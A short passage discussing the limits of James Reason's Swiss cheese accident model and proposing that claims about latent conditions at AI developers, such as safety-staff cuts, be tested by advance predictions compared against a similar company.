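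Reason acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2006, when he and his colleagues wrote that the Swiss cheese model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and that they had never intended it to be a scientific model at that level. He cared more about whether it was useful in practice. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for a picture that helps engineers and managers talk to each other, but too low a standard for a claim that a particular company is heading for a catastrophe.

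The claim that something is a latent condition can be tested if somebody makes it in advance. An assessor could predict in January that a cut in a developer's safety staff will leave more alerts unread and more flawed training tasks in use by June, then compare the developer with a similar company that made no cut. If neither number rises faster at the developer that made the cut, the assessor should stop calling the cut a latent condition for those safeguards, even if that developer later has an accident.
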